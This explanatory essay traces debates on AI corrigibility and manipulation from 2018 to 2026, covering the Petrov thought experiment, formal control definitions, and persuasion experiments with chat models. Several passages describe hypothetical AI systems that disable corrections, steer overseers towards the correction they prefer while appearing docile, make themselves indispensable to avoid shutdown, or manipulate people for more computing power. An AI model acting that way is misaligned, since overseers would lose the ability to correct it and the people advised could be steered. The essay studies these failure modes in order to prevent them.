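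At first zhukeepa claimed that such an AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men. Christiano replied that the agent he had in mind looks for actions that a human would approve of when shown them. It doesn't look for actions that would win it more approval after it carried them out, so it has no reason to make its overseer easier to please. In response, zhukeepa withdrew the claim about yes-men but still expected the AI to change people in some undesirable direction. A person who enthusiastically accepts one suggestion after another could end up changed in a vast range of ways, and zhukeepa thought most of them were bad.

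They also disagreed about what manipulation is. In zhukeepa's view, an AI could manipulate people while believing it was helping them. Christiano answered that an AI which optimises its behaviour to have some effect on a human is "practically the central case" that corrigibility should exclude, whatever the AI thinks it is doing. He didn't understand what the problem was if the AI isn't optimising for such an effect. Christiano's standard is stricter than Shah's. A sincere messiah might pass Shah's test because he has no ulterior motive, but he fails Christiano's if he picks his words for their effect on his followers. Wei Dai's honest persuader could pass both, because it aims to explain clearly and persuades by accident.

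Christiano's main complaint was that the story had little to do with AI. A civilisation could reach the same dead end by gradually inventing new technologies and getting smarter. The one relevant difference he saw was that AI might speed up other kinds of progress more than deliberation, but he called that a separate problem needing separate solutions. A commenter asked what would happen if the alignment method itself favoured the wrong kinds of progress, in which case people would have to solve both problems together. Wei Dai set much the same condition in the thread under Armstrong's post, saying he could accept a division of labour if the separate work was compatible with Christiano's approach, and Christiano agreed.

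### When no action is corrigible

In August, Armstrong reported Yudkowsky's view that an AI may have no corrigible action available, in which case all it can do is say so. In the charity example, if the billionaire asked the AI to shape his values, it would tell him that it couldn't do this corrigibly. Armstrong accepted that this made corrigibility immune to his example, though the AI would then be withholding its help.

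On 11 September, Armstrong followed this with a case in which saying so might not be the best choice, based on Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. In Armstrong's version, Petrov is tracking what look like incoming missiles. The attack pattern seems unlikely, and he has decided not to tell his leaders. His corrigible AI then asks whether he needs advice, and he requests documentation on how computer detection can malfunction. The AI has only a few minutes, so it can start him on just one of two introductory texts, A or B.

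The AI can predict what Petrov will do in every case. If he reads text A, he will warn his superiors, which might start a nuclear war. If he reads text B, he won't warn them. If the AI says it cannot answer, he will also warn them, because the conversation has disrupted his thinking. If the AI had said nothing from the beginning, he would have kept to his decision and warned nobody.

Refusing to answer therefore has the same result as giving the user text A, so an AI can't count on a refusal to leave its user unchanged. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who said only that an AI may have no corrigible action. He could accept that announcing this sometimes does harm. One could blame the AI for speaking up at all, since it could foresee everything that followed, but staying silent would also be a choice with a known result.

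One commenter thought the AI should say something more useful than that it couldn't answer, such as that its texts are inconclusive and won't help Petrov solve his problem. If a radar expert says only that they can't answer, the listener doesn't know why, whereas if they say the evidence is inconclusive, the listener learns that nobody can tell a glitch from a real signal here. A cautious person may then become more confident that it is a glitch. The AI could also tell Petrov that one text would lead him to raise the alarm and the other wouldn't. Either statement would still influence him, but he would know this and could allow for it.

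Another commenter proposed that the AI predict what Petrov would tell it to do if he considered the whole situation beforehand, without time pressure, and then do that. This gives the AI an instruction to follow if the calm Petrov has a settled view and would give the same answer however the AI put the question.

### Choosing a text without choosing an outcome

Christiano thought the AI could simply give Petrov the better text. Petrov wants an introduction to be true and to get to the point quickly, and if it engages his sympathies, he wants it to do so in a way he endorses. He doesn't judge a text by which decision it will lead him to, because if he already knew which decision he wanted, he wouldn't need to read anything. Christiano argued that the AI should also choose by the features of the texts, rather than reason backwards from their effect on Petrov. Petrov's values will change as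 a result, but they are always changing, and part of the point of an aligned AI is to help people with that process in the way they want.

Armstrong replied that Petrov might have two underdeveloped sets of preferences, say for human survival and for loyalty, and that the AI's choice of text will force him towards one of them. He thought Christiano had merely moved the problem up a level, from what Petrov values to how Petrov wants to deliberate. People's preferences about deliberation are probably even less consistent than their ordinary ones, and at the next level up, only a few philosophers have worked-out preferences. So the AI still has to pick one set of preferences and impose it. If nobody looks at the outcome, Armstrong expected either a random walk or a steady push from some process hidden inside the definition of corrigibility. He compared Christiano's approach to failed safety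 proposals that check whether each step sounds good but overlook that the whole "may cause extinction of sentient life".

Christiano denied that he had gone up a level. He argued that Petrov's preference is an ordinary one. Petrov may like one option better than another, but he would rather have whichever option he would pick after thinking for a while. Christiano also rejected the dilemma between a random walk and a hidden push. People often think about a problem without knowing the answer in advance, and nobody calls that a random walk. They work hard to reach the right answer, and they do so without choosing a conclusion first and then looking for reasoning that leads to it.

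This is a good reply for questions that have a right answer, such as whether the radar has malfunctioned. A more accurate text should make Petrov more likely to decide that question correctly. The reply is less convincing for a choice between loyalty and survival, or between charities, if Armstrong is right that the person's values leave several answers open. Two texts could then be equally accurate and brief but lead to different decisions, and the AI couldn't use the features Christiano listed to choose between them.

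Another commenter asked whether Armstrong's underlying worry was that the AI knows what will happen. If it didn't know, it could pick the more informative text, and the result would be no more of a random walk than if Petrov had chosen a text himself, read it and made up his mind. The commenter added that the AI's knowledge doesn't take the choice away from Petrov, just as people in a deterministic universe still make choices even if someone could predict them. The problem arises when the AI *uses* the prediction, because it is then choosing between a future with a warning and one without, and shares the decision with Petrov. The commenter therefore suggested that the AI ignore the prediction when deciding. Someone replied that this needs no sophisticated technology, since the AI can base its choice on other features of the texts.

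Having the AI ignore its own predictions removes its aim, which was Christiano's concern, and answers much of the Petrov case. But the AI can still be biased in judging which text is more informative. If Petrov picks a text for himself, his bias affects one decision, whereas an AI that advises many people could bias all their decisions in the same direction, so Wei Dai's objection still applies.

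Christiano said he understood Wei Dai's position and regarded their disagreement as quantitative. They differed over how much value drift would come from errors in understanding deliberation, compared with the problem of alignment proper. He said he might change his mind if he became more optimistic about solving alignment in his narrow sense. He wrote that he did not yet understand Armstrong's position if it was different from Wei Dai's.

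Armstrong attributed his disagreement with Christiano to differing intuitions. He thought they both accepted that corrigibility makes sense between humans in typical situations, and that thought experiments, such as giving a person more time to reflect, can extend it somewhat. He thought they might also agree that it has no unique definition. But he doubted that any well-defined version would work for arbitrary agents dealing with humans. He had seen the same problem with "low impact", the idea of an AI that changes the world as little as possible, which also seems clear in everyday cases but is very hard to scale up. He had often argued that human preferences are full of contradictions too, but he was more optimistic about resolving them across all of a person's preferences than only in those about corrigibility. The only version of corrigibility that made sense to him was an AI that looks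 at what people's preferences will become and tries to minimise the rigging of that process. He ended by asking Christiano for an example of a specific setup with some corrigible features, rather than a general assurance that corrigibility would solve the problem.

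## Later attempts to separate advice from manipulation, 2020 to 2026

Nobody in the 2018 debate had a precise definition of manipulation, and much of the later work was an attempt to supply one or to do without one.

In 2021 the alignment researcher Alex Turner showed why an AI that never resists correction may still not be corrigible. In his example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and its reward depends only on where it is after ten moves. Its overseers plan to correct it early on so that it goes to A, but it can disable the correction first and then go anywhere. This gives four possible endings, because the agent can reach A with or without the correction but B and C only without it. Across all the ways of assigning a set of rewards to these endings, accepting the correction is best at most a quarter of the time. An agent strictly prefers to accept a correction towards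 A only if it already wanted to end up there.

This assumes that the overseers make the same correction whatever the agent does. Suppose instead that the agent prefers C, and that its overseers will send it to A, B or C depending on how it behaves. It then has no need to disable anything. It behaves in whatever way gets them to choose C, and obeys. The more the available corrections vary, the likelier it is that one of them suits the agent's original goal, so it has less reason to avoid correction and more reason to steer the people making it. Overseers who watched only for resistance would see a perfectly docile agent. (Turner has since warned that the analysis treats reward as an AI's goal, which he now considers a misconception.)

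In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt tried to define control in a way that excludes such steering. They describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them", and replace the vague "inappropriately" with a condition on the human. The human must be vigilant, which means asking for shutdown whenever they can expect, given what they know, a worse result from letting the AI continue. The AI must keep the human vigilant and shut down on request. It must also ensure that shutting down does no net harm, so that it can't avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. An AI that meets these conditions provably does people no harm on average.

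Vigilance rules out threats, lies and withheld information when the AI uses them to avoid shutdown, but it allows much other manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human needn't shut it down, because it does good on balance.

Much also depends on the word "worse", which means worse by the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who had this function could build an AI to maximise it, and would have much less use for instructions. This is very close to Armstrong's first two claims. They hope that existing methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan, can approximate vigilance well enough without full knowledge of human values. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, which discusses the same result, adds that someone still has to argue that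 an AI which doesn't intentionally manipulate people will leave them vigilant. Wei Dai's honest persuader is a reason to doubt that such an AI would do so.

### Penalising every change of values

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. He feared that any other goal would give the AI reasons to gather power and resist interference, and that these would outweigh its corrigibility. He also thought that corrigibility was much simpler than human values, and that a slightly wrong version of it would be easier to recover from.

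His formal version starts by measuring power, or how much a person's values shape the world through their actions. In his example, Queen Alice rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time, and her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, so her average meal is worth 44.5 to her. If her orders were based on randomly chosen tastes instead, the average would be 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31, and it rises to about 57 with perfect servants. But if the servants read her body language and bring pizza regardless of what she orders, her power is zero, even though she eats pizza every day. If they ever misread her, she can't correct them by ordering something else.

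An AI that aims only to increase people's power might manipulate them by reshaping their values entirely. Harms had no definition of manipulation that would rule this out. As a stopgap, he multiplied the gain in power by a number that measures how closely the person's values match what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. The number is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the values diverge. Suppose one plan adds 50 points of power with a match of 0.6, and another adds 35 points and leaves the person's values unchanged. The first scores 30 and the second 35, so the AI chooses the second. Doing nothing is the baseline policy here, like the ID check in Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert example.

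Harms acknowledged that the penalty applies to every change of values, including changes the person would welcome on reflection, and that it discourages activities "as benign as talking about the history of philosophy". Such an AI would be little help to Armstrong's billionaire in choosing a charity. Harms added that the AI might even brainwash people into unlearning what they had picked up from it.

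A commenter pointed out that the AI also couldn't protect anyone from other manipulators, because they would have succeeded if it had done nothing. Harms agreed, and thought the AI couldn't even provide general tools for self-defence. In the extreme case, it might itself manipulate the person, to bring their values back to where they would have been if it had done nothing.

Harms suggested comparing over a much shorter time. Each minute, the AI has a one in 10³⁰ chance of freezing, and it compares the person's values with what they would be if it had just frozen for that minute. One minute without the AI changes very little, so it can build defences when someone asks for them. But he accepted that over a long period the person's values may end up far from what they would have been without the AI. Small pushes can therefore accumulate while barely lowering the AI's score, which is the problem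 Armstrong saw in a random walk.

In November 2025 Harms withdrew the whole formula because of a fault in the measure of power. The measure subtracts one imagined case from another, and the subtracted case is the one in which a person's actions match their values. An AI can raise its score by making that case terrible, even though it is the case people are normally in. Harms still thinks corrigibility is a promising target, but he discarded the formalism "except to use as a cautionary tale". None of the researchers who read the formula seem to have noticed the fault for over a year, which shows how easily a measure of manipulation can go wrong, though not that one is impossible.

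Harms also became less confident in Christiano's basin of attraction after talking to Jeremy Gillen. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. The shipbuilders can fix every leak they find there, but to prepare the ship for ten years of ocean storms they need a theory of what storms do to ships. Similarly, he expects testing of a nearly corrigible AI to remove the visible faults and then stop helping, so that the AI will have to guess about the remaining faults, much as its developers will.

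### Free will and the everyday idea of manipulation

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, doubts that a precise definition of manipulation exists. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, wanted one for his plan to give an AI a desire for people to feel good, together with social scruples such as respect for norms and for other people's preferences. He worries that the desire will outweigh the scruples. An AI that wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible could gradually shift norms until they allow what it wants, without breaking any. A firm aversion to manipulating people might prevent this, but only if someone can specify what counts as manipulation.

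Byrnes first describes how people ordinarily distinguish advice from manipulation. They picture a self that originates its own desires, with no earlier cause. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will and regard Ahmed as his instrument. If Ahmed presses it because he wants to, they trace it no further than Ahmed. The ideas of empowerment, responsibility and corrigibility depend on the same picture. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

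But real desires have causes. An empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that makes a person want food, and Byrnes remarks that he might see himself as "puppeteered" by it. The better an observer can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was that person's own. A very capable AI would come to see people somewhat as someone balancing rocks sees the rocks, as a system that responds predictably to each push. By this analogy, the AI could decide not to think about where people will end up, but it couldn't leave the decision to them.

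Perhaps a confused concept can still be useful. Someone to whom the moon seems to follow them on a night walk can still plan lunar trajectories at NASA. Byrnes replies that the engineer plans with a different and better model of the moon. He argues that an AI would also plan with its best model of people, and that the idea of manipulation belongs to the model it has stopped using. He sees something similar in people who become good at influencing others. They mostly use the skill and think of it as inspiration or charismatic leadership.

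Byrnes's account of where the everyday idea of manipulation comes from is plausible, though parts of the idea don't depend on free will. One commenter defined deception without mentioning free will, as A telling H falsehoods or half-truths and H acting on the resulting mistakes in a way that serves A's preferences. That definition covers Bob and the button but not the billionaire's charity lesson, in which every statement may be true. Byrnes's argument is stronger for Armstrong's hard cases, which don't involve deception.

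### Replacements for the everyday idea

Byrnes reviewed the substitutes he could find and called Harms's stopgap worse than Harms had admitted, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms answered that he meant to protect only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. His AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, which would change their plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them harrowing stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated the objection, but he still didn't know how to build the distinction into the kind of AI he studies. The distinction is also hard to apply to the billionaire, who is asking for help with the values that Harms would have the AI leave alone.

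Another option is to compare a person's views with what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. The AI is advising them if it moves them towards those conclusions, and manipulating them if it moves them away. Byrnes thought this worth considering, but he had no idea how to train for it, and he wasn't sure that unlimited reflection has a definite result. He also wondered whether this still counts as defining manipulation or is closer to teaching the AI human values outright, which is presumably how Armstrong would see it.

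Minimising the AI's impact on people doesn't help separate advice from manipulation, since good advice can change a life as much as bad advice. The researcher Abram Demski suggested defining an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its methods. This doesn't help either, because a person who is brainwashed into wanting paperclips and then devises a brilliant plan to make them still counts as an agent.

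The most serious candidate is an AI that supplies relevant information and doesn't care what people end up wanting. This resembles Christiano's test of what the AI is trying to achieve. Byrnes agreed that it fits the everyday idea well, but he rejected it because he most wants advanced AI to discover important, unintuitive truths and explain them. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and tries other approaches until the point is clear. It is therefore trying to change the listener's beliefs, which are entangled with desires. He thinks an AI that didn't care whether anyone understood would be useless for this work.

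A commenter found what looks like a gap in this argument. An AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for any particular conclusion. If they understood an argument and dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not try to persuade them further. Teachers do this when they explain a philosophical position they don't hold, and it answers the claim that only an AI with a stake in the conclusion can explain anything hard. This approach doesn't settle which arguments to explain first, or how vividly. It also doesn't prevent sincere error. Another commenter observed that a religious believer or conspiracy theorist may be just as eager to help people understand, and may be unable to tell that they are wrong.

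People could also judge for themselves what counts as manipulation. One commenter said he would instruct an obedient AI not to do anything he would consider manipulative and to report any borderline cases. If it admitted that it liked pink ponies and meant to keep stressing how wonderful they are, he could forbid it. Someone objected that an AI with even a slight wish for ponies would look for ways to influence him that he wouldn't recognise as manipulation, or would steer him away from the question that exposed it. The first commenter replied that an AI which mainly wants to follow instructions would use its full intelligence to avoid manipulating him. The two were imagining different AIs, and the safeguard works only if the AI's wish to obey outweighs its other wishes. Byrnes also worried about relying on human judgement because it can shift over time.

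The same discussion included a more elaborate scheme from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. As one commenter understood it, the AI considers every action open to it and the future self of the person that each would produce, and it takes an action only if those future selves, taken together, approve. Suppose the AI could show someone an advertisement so persuasive that they would devote the world to paperclips. Most of the person's future selves never saw the advertisement. They would learn what it leads to and hate it, so the AI doesn't show it.

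The scheme handles extreme persuasion better than it handles undecided values. Suppose one powerful experience would make a person care more about cats, and no comparable experience exists for dogs. If the AI gives equal weight to the futures with and without the experience, the person moves half as far towards cats as the experience would take them. Other weights would produce a different shift, and the person's present values don't determine which weights are right. The commenter thought the scheme would give terrible results with extremely capable AI if people relied only on future humans, but might be good enough in practice if they could hand over to a trustworthy AI before AI became that capable.

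Byrnes guessed that none of these concepts has a precise definition useful for alignment. He limited his argument to brain-like AI and declined to comment on language models.

### Wentworth's reply

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave what he considered the best argument that such a definition exists. A general intelligence solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones and passing them to parts of itself. A part could often do its own job better by taking over another part. If the parts did this all the time, the system could never finish anything complicated. Capable minds must therefore have some method of keeping their parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth guessed that different minds would converge on the same method. He called the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it does not show what that method is.

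Byrnes answered with the example of a wet sweater that he wants to wear tonight to look nice. He has ten minutes to dry it, and the only way is to use the dryer's highest heat, which would shrink it. His mind doesn't solve this by deleting the wish to look nice, and he thinks this is because the mind has no separate part that works only on drying the sweater. He compared thinking about a plan to looking at a large painting, where the eye focuses on one patch but the rest remains in mind as context. The only lesson he drew for AI was that it should keep its overseer's preferences in the back of its mind and drop any idea that would offend them, which many people already regard as the obvious plan.

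Wentworth objected that the drying part has no reason to delete the goal of looking nice. It would instead take over more of the mind's attention, leaving less for that goal. He said this happens to people constantly, when they become absorbed in a subtask and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed that it happens, but said people later notice the failure and learn from it.

Wentworth's correction weakens his own case a little. If human minds are generally intelligent even though their parts often hijack one another, then general intelligence requires only that this doesn't happen too much. Going from the parts of a mind to a person and an AI is also a large step. Drying the sweater serves a goal that already exists, and the wider mind can check the result against that goal. The billionaire has no settled view of what makes a charity good, so the AI has nothing comparable to check its lesson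 against. A solution to Wentworth's problem might explain how to avoid changing an existing goal, but not how to help someone form a new one.

### How persuasive chat models are

Armstrong imagined an AI that could convince anyone of anything in an enjoyable hour. The largest test of persuasion by chat models so far is far less dramatic. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, some of which had extra training specifically in persuasion. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the researchers also checked the models' factual accuracy. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the participants were from the UK and took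 part in about 91,000 conversations.

In *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, Beckwith summarises a study which found that extra training and the instructions given to the model did most to make it persuasive. Model size and tailoring the message to the individual mattered less, and even small, freely available models could persuade people effectively. Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy.

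*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) gives a sense of the size of such effects. It describes a separate experiment, published in *Nature*, that randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot favouring either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That shift is noticeable on a subject where many people have firm views, but it leaves most of them with roughly the same opinion as before.

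These results don't support the premise that an AI can talk anyone into anything, though they don't rule it out for later models. The trade-off with accuracy suggests that some of the models' persuasiveness came at the expense of the truth, which a rule against false statements could address. Such a rule would do little about Wei Dai's honest persuader, which changes people's minds by accident. The experiments didn't test this kind of influence, because their models were trying to persuade. To measure it, researchers would have to ask models only to inform people, then check whether people's views all shifted in the same direction.
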